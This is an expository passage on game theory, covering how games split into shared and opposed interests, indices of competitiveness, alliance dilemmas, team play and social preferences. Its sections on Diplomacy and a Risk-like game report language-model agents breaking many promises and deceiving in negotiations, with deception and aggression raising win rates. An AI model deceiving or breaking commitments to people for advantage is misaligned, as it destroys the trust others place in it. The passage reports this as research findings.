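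That assumption can create a shared interest where there was none. In matching pennies, suppose Alice gets 100 if the coins match and Bob gets 1 if they don't. If no payments are possible, this is pure conflict, and the large shared part in the calculation is an artefact of Alice's scale. But if the numbers are dollars, Alice can pay Bob to match her, and both can be better off. Being able to pay turns the pure conflict into a mixed game, as the chance to give did for Holmes and Moriarty.

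A game with more than two players can still be split this way. Each player receives the group's average payoff in the shared part and their own payoff minus that average in the opposed part. But the minimax theorem covers only two players, so, as Kalai and Kalai note, it no longer supplies a value for the opposed part. Shiran Rachmilevitch showed in 2019 that, with more than two players, the axioms contradict one another once a mild condition is added about dummies, players who have no real part in the game.

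Kohlberg and Neyman get around this in *Cooperative strategic games* by defining a value for any number of players that accounts for the threats they can make against one another. For two players, it agrees with Kalai and Kalai's value. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) treats each coalition as one side and everyone outside it as the other, so that minimax can be used again. It follows Coco-Q, an algorithm that brought the coco value to learning agents. These values all require more than a single contest between opposed players, because they depend on who might team up with whom.

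### Three games with the same incentives

The coco value compares one player's payoff with another's. But to choose a move, a player who wants only a high payoff just needs to compare the results of their own possible moves. Suppose someone promises Player 1 a bonus of 10 whenever Player 2 gives. The bonus can raise Player 1's payoff, but it is no reason for Player 1 to give or withhold, because Player 1's move doesn't affect whether the bonus arrives.

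Players' incentives don't change if we add to one player's payoff an amount that depends only on the other player's move. Two games that differ only by such additions are strategically equivalent, meaning that a player who changes their own move gains or loses the same amount in both games. Equivalent games have the same dominant moves and the same Nash equilibria.

Suppose a gift in the giving game is worth only 1 to the receiver instead of 3. Each player's payoff is then the other's gift minus their own, so the game is zero-sum. Now suppose instead that each gift is a parcel that costs the sender 1 in postage and the receiver 1 in customs duty. Each player's payoff is then minus the total number of gifts, so the game is one of common interest.

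| | Both give | Only Player 1 gives | Only Player 2 gives | Neither gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Giving game** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Zero-sum version** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Common-interest version** | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In all three games, a player gains exactly 1 by withholding, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to withhold. Compared with mutual giving, this leaves each player 2 worse off in the giving game and equally well off in the zero-sum version. In the common-interest version, it is the best possible outcome for both.

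Schelling's versions of the Holmes and Moriarty story had the same moves but different incentives, so the two men would have behaved differently once they knew which game they were in. Here the incentives are the same too, so an observer could know exactly how much each player would gain from each change of move and still be unable to tell a social dilemma from a fight or a partnership.

Some learning programs would also be unable to tell the three games apart. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, study multiplicative weights update. In this method, a player keeps a running total of what each available move would have earned so far, and the probability of choosing a move grows exponentially with its total. If the other player gives, the gift adds the same amount to the totals for both giving and withholding, whether that amount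 is 3, 1 or −1, so it doesn't change the ratio of the two probabilities. Two such learners that started with the same totals would therefore make the same choices, round by round, in all three games.

### Potential and harmonic games

In *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), Candogan, Menache and colleagues developed a way of splitting games that sets these irrelevant additions aside. They draw each outcome as a point and connect two points with a line if one player can switch between them by changing only their own move. An arrow on each line shows the direction in which that player gains, and a number shows how much. Any part of a player's payoff that depends only on other players' moves doesn't affect the arrows or numbers, so Candogan and colleagues put it in a separate "nonstrategic" component. They then split the arrows into two further components.

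One is the potential component, in which each outcome has a number called its potential and every arrow points toward higher potential. A player who changes their move gains exactly as much as the potential rises. A game that fits this pattern is called a potential game, and it is strategically equivalent to a common-interest game in which everyone's payoff is the potential. If the game is finite and players take turns making moves that improve their own payoffs, they must eventually reach an outcome where no one can gain by changing their move. Every finite potential game therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise.

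The other is the harmonic component, in which the arrows run in circles, as they do in matching pennies. If both coins show heads, Bob gains by switching to tails, Alice then gains by following him, Bob gains by switching back, and so on. Games with no potential component are called harmonic games. They almost never have an equilibrium in which no player randomises, but it is always an equilibrium for every player to choose among their moves with equal probability.

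The giving game is a potential game. The height of each outcome is minus the number of gifts, and all the arrows lead up toward mutual withholding. A player's payoff is the sum of a potential component and a nonstrategic component. The potential component is 1/2 for withholding and −1/2 for giving. The nonstrategic component is 2.5 if the other player gives and −0.5 if the other player withholds. The two other versions of the game differ only in the nonstrategic component.

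Candogan and colleagues describe the potential component as capturing common interests and the harmonic component as capturing conflict. By that description, the giving game has no conflict, even though each player would like to receive without giving. The zero-sum version has none either, even though one player can gain only what the other loses. The description fits the direction of the arrows but doesn't tell us how well the players do.

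In *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) set aside nonstrategic terms and split the rest of a two-player game into a common-interest component, a zero-sum component, and a component that is strategically equivalent to both kinds of game. In this last component, what a player gains by changing moves doesn't depend on what the other player does, so there is usually a dominant move. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they say the effects of common and conflicting interests cancel out. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) describes the leftover component similarly, as either having both cooperative and competitive features or being trivial.

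Not every Prisoner's Dilemma belongs there. For games with two moves each, Hwang and Rey-Bellet's conditions come down to one number per player:

d = (top left) − (bottom left) − (top right) + (bottom right)

The quantity d measures how much a player's gain from changing moves depends on the other player's move. If d is the same for both players, the game is equivalent to a common-interest game. If one player's d is the negative of the other's, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. In the giving game, d is 0 for both players, so both conditions hold. But a common textbook version of the dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so d is 3 − 5 − 0 + 1 = −1 for both players, and the game is equivalent to a common-interest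 game but not to a zero-sum one.

The two diners who prefer different restaurants show how much of a conflict can disappear this way. For both of them d is 3, so their game also has a common-interest equivalent. In that game, each diner gets 0 if they eat together at either restaurant, −1 if each eats alone at their favourite, and −2 if each eats alone at the place they like less. The disagreement about where to eat together disappears because it never affected their incentives, since neither diner can move a shared meal to the other restaurant by acting alone.

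Candogan and colleagues prefer their split to the one into averages and leads, and one of their examples shows why. Two players each get 1 for one of their moves and −1 for the other move, whatever the other player does. Neither affects the other's payoff, but the split into averages and leads still gives their game an opposed part. Whenever one player does well and the other does badly, that part shows a gain for one at the other's expense. It measures inequality here, and it would be wrong to call that competition.

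### What incentives leave out

The nonstrategic component doesn't affect which outcomes are equilibria, but it has a large effect on how good those equilibria are for the players. Candogan and colleagues prove that in any game with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, changing only the nonstrategic component can make such equilibria the only Pareto-optimal outcomes. Turning the giving game into its common-interest version does this, because mutual withholding changes from a wasteful outcome to the best one.

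Eight numbers specify a game with two players and two moves each. *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (2015) reports that four of these eight dimensions determine the Nash equilibria, two set the general level of each player's payoffs, and two affect other features of behaviour. In the giving game, the last two measure how much each player benefits from the other's gift. So half of the information in such a game doesn't affect its equilibria, and the three versions differ only in that half.

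Incentives alone therefore can't settle whether a game is cooperative or competitive. Whether we treat the giving game as zero-sum or common-interest, we correctly predict the moves in a single round, so for that purpose the label is a matter of perspective. Once we also consider the players' welfare, the three games are easy to tell apart. The zero-sum and common-interest versions lie at opposite ends of Schelling's range, with the giving game in between.

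The discarded terms do affect behaviour once players meet repeatedly or can make binding agreements. If Player 2 will respond tomorrow to what Player 1 does today, Player 1 can influence a payoff that depends only on Player 2's move.

As with the two firms, grim trigger can sustain giving in the giving game if players value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If a gift is worth some other positive amount k to the receiver, the threshold is 1/k. In the zero-sum version k is 1, so no player who discounts the future at all would keep giving. In the common-interest version, nobody would want to give at all.

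The three games also differ when players can make contracts. A binding agreement to give raises each player's payoff by 2 in the giving game, leaves it unchanged in the zero-sum version, and lowers it by 2 in the common-interest version. The games are therefore interchangeable only for a single round without agreements. Allowing contracts does not by itself determine which deal the players will reach, since Kalai and Kalai note that games with voluntary commitments tend to have many equilibria.

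### Measuring how aligned two players are

If a game can be split into a shared part and an opposed part, comparing the sizes of the two parts might show how competitive it is. Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, propose an index of this kind. They subtract each player's average payoff, so that only the variation between outcomes remains, and calculate what share of it lies in the opposed part. For two players:

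index = Σ(a − b)² / 2Σ(a² + b²)

Here a and b are the two players' payoffs in an outcome, each minus that player's average payoff, and the sums run over all outcomes. The index is 0 for a common-interest game and 1 for a zero-sum game. In the giving game each player's average payoff is 1, and subtracting it leaves (1, 1), (−2, 2), (2, −2) and (−1, −1). The numerator is 16 + 16 = 32 and the denominator is 2 × 20 = 40, so the index is 0.8. The three versions of the game give the players the same incentives but score 0.8, 1 and 0.

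The index also distinguishes between games with the same coco value. In an online appendix, Demuynck and colleagues compare three games whose coco value is (95, 145). The first is the vendors' game from Kalai and Kalai's longer paper, which has an index of 0.51. In the second, Player 2 always gets exactly 50 more than Player 1, so both players prefer the same outcomes. The best outcome pays (95, 145) without any payment between them, and the index is 0. In the third, the players' total payoff hardly varies, and the index is 0.997. The outcome with the highest total pays (−180, 420), so Player 1 would agree to it only if sure of receiving 275 from Player 2 afterwards. The coco value rests on the assumption that such a payment can be enforced, and the index indicates how much the players would have to rely on it.

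Some evidence suggests that the index tracks behaviour. Demuynck and colleagues apply it to an experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in which participants divided their resources between production and fighting over what was produced. The index is higher when extra fighting effort has a larger effect on how the output is divided, and participants fought more in that condition.

As a measure of alignment, though, the index depends on the units of each player's payoffs, as does the split it comes from. Matching pennies scores 1, but multiplying Alice's payoffs by 100 lowers the score to 0.51 without giving either player a new reason to cooperate. The index also gives 0.5 to two people taking separate exams, which wrongly suggests that their interests are half opposed when they have nothing to do with each other.

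The correlation between the two players' payoffs avoids the first problem because it doesn't depend on units. It is −1 for matching pennies on any scale, 0 for the two exam-takers and −0.6 for the giving game. When both players' payoffs vary equally, the index is (1 − correlation)/2, which gives 0.8 again for the giving game. Both measures still count every outcome equally, including ones that no sensible player would bring about. Demuynck and colleagues' general formula can give some strategies more weight than others, but someone has to choose the weights.

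A measure based on incentives can lead to the opposite conclusion. Candogan and colleagues calculate how far a game is from the nearest potential game, and this distance is zero for the giving game and both its variants. The distance is useful for judging whether simple learning rules will converge. To judge how much the players stand to lose by acting separately, it is better to compare their total payoff at equilibrium with the best possible total. In the giving game, these totals are 0 and 4. Similar questions come up in delegation games, where people act through agents whose aims may differ from their own.

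Unlike the coco value, Demuynck and colleagues' index needs no minimax theorem, so it extends directly to larger groups. They work it out for a public goods game, in which each of N players has one unit to keep or contribute, and every unit contributed pays α to each player, the contributor included. The index is

(N − 1) / ((αN − 1)² + N − 1)

With two players and α = 3/4, a player who contributes a unit loses 1/4 on balance, and the other player gains 3/4. These amounts are a quarter of those in the giving game, and the index is again 0.8. With four players and the same α, the index falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. The contributor still loses 1/4, but three other players now gain 3/4 each.

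## Why zero-sum does not mean competitive with three or more players

In a zero-sum game with three players, two of them can still benefit from cooperating. When one player loses, the other two gain the same amount between them, so they have a reason to work together against the third.

Three players cannot all be strictly opposed to one another. Suppose Player 1 prefers one outcome to another. If Player 1 is in pure conflict with both Player 2 and Player 3, they both prefer the other outcome. This holds for every pair of outcomes, so Players 2 and 3 always agree and are on the same side. However many players there are, pure conflict can divide them into at most two camps.

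### The majority game

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (2007), in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that founded game theory, begin their treatment of three-player games with a simple majority game. Each player points at one of the others. If two players point at each other, each gains 1/2 and the third player loses 1. If no two players point at each other, nobody gains or loses. The payoffs always sum to zero, but a player can win only with a partner.

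The book's characteristic function gives the total payoff that each possible coalition can guarantee itself if everyone else unites against it. In a zero-sum game, the coalition and its opponents have opposite payoffs, so the minimax theorem gives this total. In the majority game, a single player can guarantee only −1, so two players acting separately can guarantee a total of −2, but together they can guarantee 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call a game essential if some coalition gains by forming, and inessential otherwise. Every two-player zero-sum game is inessential. For example, Moriarty can guarantee himself 3/4 and Holmes can guarantee himself −3/4, which add up to 0, the same total they would get as allies.

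In the majority game, any two players can gain by uniting, but the rules don't determine which two will. Suppose Players 1 and 2 unite, and players can pay each other. Player 3 can offer to unite with Player 1 instead and split their winnings so that Player 1 gets 3/4 rather than 1/2 and Player 3 gets 1/4 rather than losing 1. Player 2 then has a reason to make a better offer to one of them. Under any division of the winnings, some pair could do better by uniting. The totals of the three possible pairs add up to zero, because they count each player's payoff twice and all the payoffs sum to zero. At least one pair must therefore have a total of 0 or less, although they could take 1 by uniting.

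### Adding a player who makes no moves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern extended their theory of zero-sum games to all other games by adding a fictitious player who makes no moves and whose payoff is minus the sum of everyone else's. This makes any game zero-sum, including the giving game.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Added player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both give** | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| **Only Player 1 gives** | −1 | 3 | −2 |
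| **Only Player 2 gives** | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| **Neither gives** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row now adds up to zero, but the relationship between Players 1 and 2 is the same as before. Each still gains 1 by withholding, and both would still be better off under a contract to give. The same construction works on the game in which two people win a prize by naming the same number. If the prize is worth 1 to each of them, the added player gets −2 when they match and 0 when they don't, and a game of pure common interest becomes zero-sum. Since adding a player can make any game zero-sum, knowing that a game with three or more players is zero-sum doesn't tell us whether any particular two of them are rivals.

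If the added player counts, mutual giving is no longer a Pareto improvement on mutual withholding, because no change in a zero-sum game can help one player without hurting another. If that player is only a bookkeeping entry, this is no objection to giving, because nobody is worse off. If the two original players are firms in a cartel and the added player stands for their customers, the customers do pay more, and the larger table contains information that the smaller one leaves out. But someone still has to measure the customers' loss, because the construction simply sets it equal to the firms' combined gain.

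A real third party can usually also act to reduce its losses. The added player in the giving game loses 4 when both players give. If it could make binding offers, it could offer Player 1 a payment of 3 to withhold. Player 2 would then withhold as well, leaving Player 1 with 3 instead of 2 and the added player with −3 instead of −4. A fictitious player must not be able to make such an offer, since the original game contained no one who could. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore devote a section of their book to the limits on using the fictitious player.

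The second of the five senses of "perspective" was a change in the number of players counted. Counting another player can make any game zero-sum, but it does not make opponents of two people who would both gain from a deal. The extra player is worth counting only if someone outside the deal actually gains or loses by it.

### Alliance dilemmas

The giving game with its added player is a zero-sum game that contains a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2020, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind asked how often this happens when nobody has designed the game that way. They fixed the behaviour of all but two players and called the remaining two-player game an alliance dilemma if it was a social dilemma.

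Their definition of a social dilemma is broader than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and to cooperating alone. They must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed or fear. Greed means a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. Fear means a player would rather defect along with the other than be the only one to cooperate. The giving game involves both greed and fear.

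Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random symmetrical games with three players, two moves per player, and payoffs that always added up to 1. In each game, they held one player to a fixed strategy and tried eleven such strategies, from always making one move to always making the other. In 54 percent of the games, at least one of the eleven put the other two players in an alliance dilemma. The dilemmas are therefore common in small symmetrical games, but players wouldn't necessarily meet one in half of all play, because a game counted even if only one strategy produced a dilemma. Dilemmas were more common when the fixed player was predictable than when it mixed its moves.

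In one of these games, Odd One Out, a player whose move differs from the other two players' moves wins the whole prize. In another, Matching, that player gets nothing and the other two share the prize. In both games, if all three make the same move, they share the prize equally. The table shows what two potential allies get when the third player never changes move.

| | Odd One Out | Matching |
|---|---|---|
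| **Both copy the stubborn player** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| **Only Ally 1 copies** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |
| **Only Ally 2 copies** | 1, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| **Both differ** | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In Matching, the allies would do best if both differed from the stubborn player, who would then get nothing. But an ally who differs alone gets nothing, so fear leads both to copy the stubborn player. In Odd One Out, the problem is greed. An ally who differs while the other copies takes the whole prize, but if both differ, the stubborn player wins it.

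Hughes and colleagues gave the two allies a standard learning method that gradually shifts each player towards moves that have brought high rewards. In Matching, both allies learned to copy the stubborn player and got 1/3 instead of 1/2, unless they started at the best solution. In Odd One Out, both learned never to copy and got nothing.

This follows from the payoffs. In Odd One Out, suppose my ally copies with probability m. I average m/3 by copying and m by differing, so differing is always three times as good for me, even though it turns out badly when we both do it. In Matching, suppose my ally differs with probability d. I average d/2 by differing and d/2 + (1 − d)/3 by copying, so copying is better unless my ally is certain to differ. In both games, each learner correctly improves its own play given what the other is doing, and the stubborn player benefits.

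The same thing happened in Gifting, a longer game. Three players start with five chips each in their own colour. On each turn, a player must discard one of these chips or give it to someone else. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and ties split the prize. Discarding every chip is an equilibrium and gives each player 1/3. Two players who traded chips would tie for first and get 1/2 each, but each has an incentive to accept a chip and then break the deal. Three independent learners ended up discarding everything. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that copied whatever its partner did, the partner learned to give, so the learners could exploit existing reciprocity even though they had not created it themselves.

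Contracts solved the problem. On each turn, players could propose a partner and an action for each of them. If two players' proposals matched, the software forced both to carry them out. Two learners with contracts consistently tied for first and shut out a third without them. When all three could use contracts, they competed to sign them, and players who signed more tended to finish with more chips.

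Hughes and colleagues also tried fining players for breaking contracts instead of forcing them to comply. A player who signed had six turns to keep the promise and received a penalty of 1 for breaking it. Early in training, players acted at random and usually broke their contracts, so they would have learned never to sign any. To prevent this, the researchers made them sign some contracts during training. The players first learned to agree to discard together, and only later discovered agreements to give.

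Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips to a country's gross domestic product, but warn that their model is a toy. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the prize in Gifting is always 1 and trade creates nothing for the players as a group. A contract changes the division from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the allies' whole gain comes from the player they exclude. This is collusion by the definition used for the cartel, and the excluded player was better off when the other two could not trust each other.

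### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has the same problem on a much larger scale. Seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and try to capture supply centres, which let them maintain more armies and fleets. They negotiate in private, write down their orders, and reveal them at the same time. One player's army can support another player's attack, and few attacks on a defended position succeed without support. The rules don't require players to keep their promises. Only one player can win outright. A player without allies rarely gets far, even though the game is constant-sum if winning is all that matters.

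In 2022, Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy by combining a language model with a planning algorithm (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). It depended on extensive training on human games. A later analysis, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy and less to its skill in communicating. Cicero's results are therefore weak evidence that a machine had mastered alliances, even though Diplomacy depends on them.

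Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose language models play the game without special training. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. The scoring rewarded survival, territory and early victory. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2 points, just ahead of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 40.6. When the researchers removed negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew to 3.1 points. Unlike Kimi-K2, o3 had stayed on good terms with the other players even as its armies grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that it was reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, alliances were holding back the player best placed to win. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and it is based on a difference between only two models.

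Alliances also changed with the players' positions. In all but one of the models, players rated their relations with the other powers as worse when they controlled more supply centres. Players broke more promises to their neighbours, who are natural allies early in the game and natural targets later.

Duffy and colleagues tracked promises in eight games for each of four models, using another language model as the judge. On average, the models broke between 35 and 51 percent of their promises. They broke 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral, but 66 to 76 percent of their promises to support another player's units. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models kept promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that required more. Incompetence may explain part of the difference, because the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise and the models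 had particular trouble writing valid support orders.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler game, similar to the board game Risk, designed to give negotiation more weight relative to tactics. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. They can make private, non-binding deals and send troops to help one another, and the first to reach their goal wins. Some goals overlap less than others, so part of the skill is finding out whose plans fit with one's own.

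A mixed group of language-model agents won 22.2 percent of the time under the normal rules. When the researchers barred one agent from negotiating, its win rate fell to 12.3 percent, and when they told it to deal with only one opponent, it fell to 16.7 percent. The other players could still talk in both tests, so the drops measure how much an agent loses by being left out of alliances in a game with one prize. If the researchers had silenced all four players, one of them would still have won, so talk could not have raised everyone's chances at once.

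A player can mislead others about its aims and still keep most of its agreements. O'Neill and colleagues read the private reasoning that agents wrote before sending messages, and judged that the agents tried to deceive in 20.2 percent of negotiations. The rate for the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 31.2 percent, yet Gemini kept 77.7 percent of its agreements, compared with 70.2 percent for the mixed group and 65.4 percent for human players.

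Players needed partners to win, but they also benefited from taking more from those partners than they gave. Humans won 41.5 percent of their games against three AI opponents, about the same as Gemini from the same starting positions. They promised to send troops much less often than the mixed group did, 0.063 times per deal compared with 0.382. Telling an AI agent to negotiate more aggressively raised its win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 percent, and telling it to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 percent.

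### When the sides are fixed

Diplomacy players must find their allies and may lose them at any time, whereas footballers know their teammates before the match. When teams are fixed like this, a game with many players can again become a contest between two opposed sides, but only if each team can act as one player.

Suppose two teammates and an opponent each choose heads or tails. The team wins 1 from the opponent if the teammates choose the same side and the opponent chooses the other side. Otherwise no one pays anything. It is a Nash equilibrium for all three to always choose tails, although the team never wins. If one teammate switches to heads, the two no longer match, so the team still wins nothing. If both switched, they would win every time, but a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by switching alone. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium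 computation* (2026) makes this objection to using Nash equilibrium for teams.

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller proposed an alternative in 1997 called the team maxmin equilibrium, which is the Nash equilibrium that is best for the team. In this game, each teammate tosses a separate coin, and they win one time in four whatever the opponent does. They can't guarantee more than that if they choose independently. If they choose heads with probabilities p and q, they win with probability pq against tails and (1 − p)(1 − q) against heads. The product of these two numbers is never more than 1/16, so the smaller is never more than 1/4.

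The teammates can do better by secretly tossing a single coin before the game and both following it. They then always match, and they win half the time whatever the opponent does. Planning doubles the team's guarantee without changing any rule or payoff. The plan depends on secrecy, because an opponent who overhears the result can choose the same side and never lose. The teams in Moore and Berkowitz's experiment faced this difficulty because they had to talk on a telephone line shared with their opponents.

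The shared coin also restores the minimax theorem. Without it, the team can guarantee only 1/4, but the opponent can't hold the team below 1/2. The opponent must choose one side at least half the time, and teammates who know which side that is can both choose the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two figures would be equal. According to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025), games between teams generally have such a gap. With the shared coin, both figures are 1/2, and the team and its opponent are in pure conflict, like Holmes and Moriarty.

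Planning is harder when teammates learn different things during the game. Bridge partners can agree on a system before the deal, but they may not show each other their cards. Theorists can still treat the pair as one player who makes every move for both partners but, when acting for one, forgets what the other has seen. The result is a two-player zero-sum game with a forgetful player, and finding the team's best plan is generally intractable. Anagnostides and colleagues note that finding a team maxmin equilibrium is also NP-hard, and that some natural learning methods fail to converge even with two players on each side. Their proof that such games are as hard as games in general helps explain this failure.

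Treating a team as one player also requires its members to have identical payoffs, a condition stated in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025). Suppose that in the coin game, one teammate gets three-quarters of the prize when the team wins with heads, and the other gets three-quarters when it wins with tails. Their opponent carelessly chooses tails 60 percent of the time. The team would win most often by always choosing heads, but the teammate who profits from tails would average 0.15. If both always chose tails, the team would win 40 percent of the time, but that teammate would average 0.30.

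## How players' aims and self-understanding change the game

The teammate who profits from tails has a reason to spoil the team's plan only if they care about their own share more than the team's winnings. If both teammates wanted the team to win as often as possible, both would choose heads, and the unequal shares wouldn't matter. What players care about, the third of the five senses of "perspective", is more fundamental than the choice of units or the number of players counted, because it determines what the payoffs are.

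### The payoffs given and the payoffs acted on

In the 1970s, the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished two tables of payoffs. The given matrix lists what each person directly gets from each outcome, such as money, time or comfort. But people also care about other things, such as what their partner gets, and the effective matrix shows how much each outcome is worth to them once they take these into account. People act on the effective matrix, so two couples with the same given matrix may behave differently.

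Payoffs measure what players want, so the effective matrix is the actual game. The given matrix is the actual game only if the players want nothing except the amounts in it, as the players in the giving game have so far.

Suppose the amounts in the giving game are dollars, and each player also puts a weight w on the other's dollars:

effective payoff = own dollars + w × other player's dollars

A player with w = 0 cares only about their own money. At w = 1 they care about both players' money equally, and at w = −1 they want to be as far ahead of the other as possible. The table shows the game when both players have the same w.

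| | w = −1 | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both give** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Only Player 1 gives** | −4, 4 | −1, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Only Player 2 gives** | 4, −4 | 3, −1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Neither gives** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game is zero-sum at w = −1 and common-interest at w = 1. Kalai and Kalai split the game into an opposed part and a shared part, and the payoffs in these two versions are exactly twice those in the corresponding parts. So each part of this arithmetic split is also a game that people with certain aims would play.

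Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If a player values the other's payoff at w times their own, giving changes their effective payoff by −1 + 3w, so it is the better move when w is more than 1/3, whatever the other player does. When w is between −1 and 1/3, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, two players who care about each other a fifth as much as about themselves will both withhold, though both would prefer that both gave. When w is between 1/3 and 1, the dilemma is gone, but some conflict remains because each player would still rather receive a one-sided gift than make one.

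If both players place the same weight w on each other's money, the game is one of pure conflict only when w is exactly −1. At w = −2, each player cares more about hurting the other than about their own money, so both prefer mutual withholding to mutual giving, which would make the other richer. They therefore have a common interest, which they satisfy by withholding, without any contract.

The players' weights can also differ. If Player 1 has a weight of 1 and Player 2 a weight of 0, Player 1 gives and Player 2 withholds, so Player 1 loses a dollar but has an effective payoff of 2. To classify this game, we need to know what both players want. As with the coco value, we also need a common unit, which dollars provide here.

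Players might care about each other's satisfaction instead of each other's money, and that satisfaction might in turn depend on their own. If u₁ and u₂ are the dollars and v₁ and v₂ the satisfactions, then v₁ = u₁ + wv₂ and v₂ = u₂ + wv₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives v₁ = (u₁ + wu₂)/(1 − w²). As long as w is between −1 and 1, this is the earlier effective payoff, u₁ + wu₂, multiplied by a positive constant, so the game hasn't changed.

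### Social value orientation

Psychologists have a way to estimate such weights. The Noba Project's *Cooperation*, a textbook chapter, defines social value orientation as a person's preferences when dividing resources between themselves and others. People generally fall into three types: cooperative, individualistic and competitive. In one task that sorts them, a person chooses between three divisions:

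- A: 500 for themselves and 100 for the other person
- B: 500 for each
- C: 550 for themselves and 300 for the other person

A competitive person tends to choose A, which gives the largest lead. A cooperative person tends to choose B, which gives the largest total and an even split, and an individualist tends to choose C.

Option A is worth 500 + 100w, B is worth 500 + 500w and C is worth 550 + 300w. B is best when w is above 1/4, A is best when w is below −1/4, and C is best in between. Someone with a weight of 0.3 would therefore choose B and count as cooperative, but would still withhold in the giving game, where the threshold is 1/3.

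The threshold can depend on what the other player does. In the Noba Project's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get $5 each and two defectors get $2 each, while a lone defector gets $8 and the cooperator nothing. Cooperating is better against a defector when w is above 1/3, but against a cooperator only when w is above 3/5. Two players with w = 1/2 would therefore each want to do the opposite of what the other does, as in Chicken, although both would give in the giving game.

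These orientations predict behaviour outside the task. In an experiment cited by the Noba Project, participants took turns drawing points worth real money from a shared pool that slowly refilled. Cooperative participants took less than the others. Cooperative people are also more likely to commute by public transport, although it is hard to tell from a survey of commuters how much this reflects concern for others rather than where they live and what they can afford.

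A fixed weight is only one way for people to transform a game. Suppose both players in the giving game feel guilty about taking a gift without giving one, and the guilt lowers their payoff for doing so from 3 to 1. Each player now does better by making the same choice as the other. This is a Stag Hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Giving is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to give.

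If each player also takes enough pride in giving alone to raise the payoff for it from −1 to 1, a one-sided gift is worth 1 to each player, mutual giving 2 and mutual withholding 0. Their interests then agree completely. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes the same progression from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt to a fully aligned game, brought about by changing how the players rank the outcomes.

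### What should we do?

Caring about the other player doesn't solve every problem of cooperation. In Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without talking. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and 0 otherwise. It is surprisingly hard to say why they should choose High, even though it seems the obvious choice. If I expect you to choose Low, I should choose Low too, so both players choosing Low is a Nash equilibrium. I should choose High only if I think you are more than 1/3 likely to do the same, and your choice depends in the same way on what you expect from me.

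Being less selfish doesn't help the players solve the puzzle, because they already want the same outcome and have no conflict to remove. If each player adds the other's payoff to their own with a weight of 1, the puzzle stays the same and every payoff doubles, to 4 for matching on High, 2 for matching on Low, and 0 otherwise.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people sometimes reason as members of a team. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will probably do?" They look for the best combination of moves, which in Hi-Lo is for both to choose High, and do their part in it. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) gives a formal version. A team utility function assigns a number to each combination of moves, and a team reasoning equilibrium is a combination with the highest number. If the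 function rises when the members' payoffs rise, no Pareto improvement on that combination is possible.

Team reasoning does not always give a complete answer. When players must name the same integer, every matching pair is equally good for the team, so they still need something like Schelling's observation that 1 stands out. Team reasoning is also not the only explanation for choosing High. A player who thinks the other will choose at random should choose High too, since the other then has a 1/2 chance of choosing High, and High is the better choice whenever that chance is above 1/3. But that player succeeds by underestimating a partner who has thought about the problem, whereas two team reasoners can understand each other correctly.

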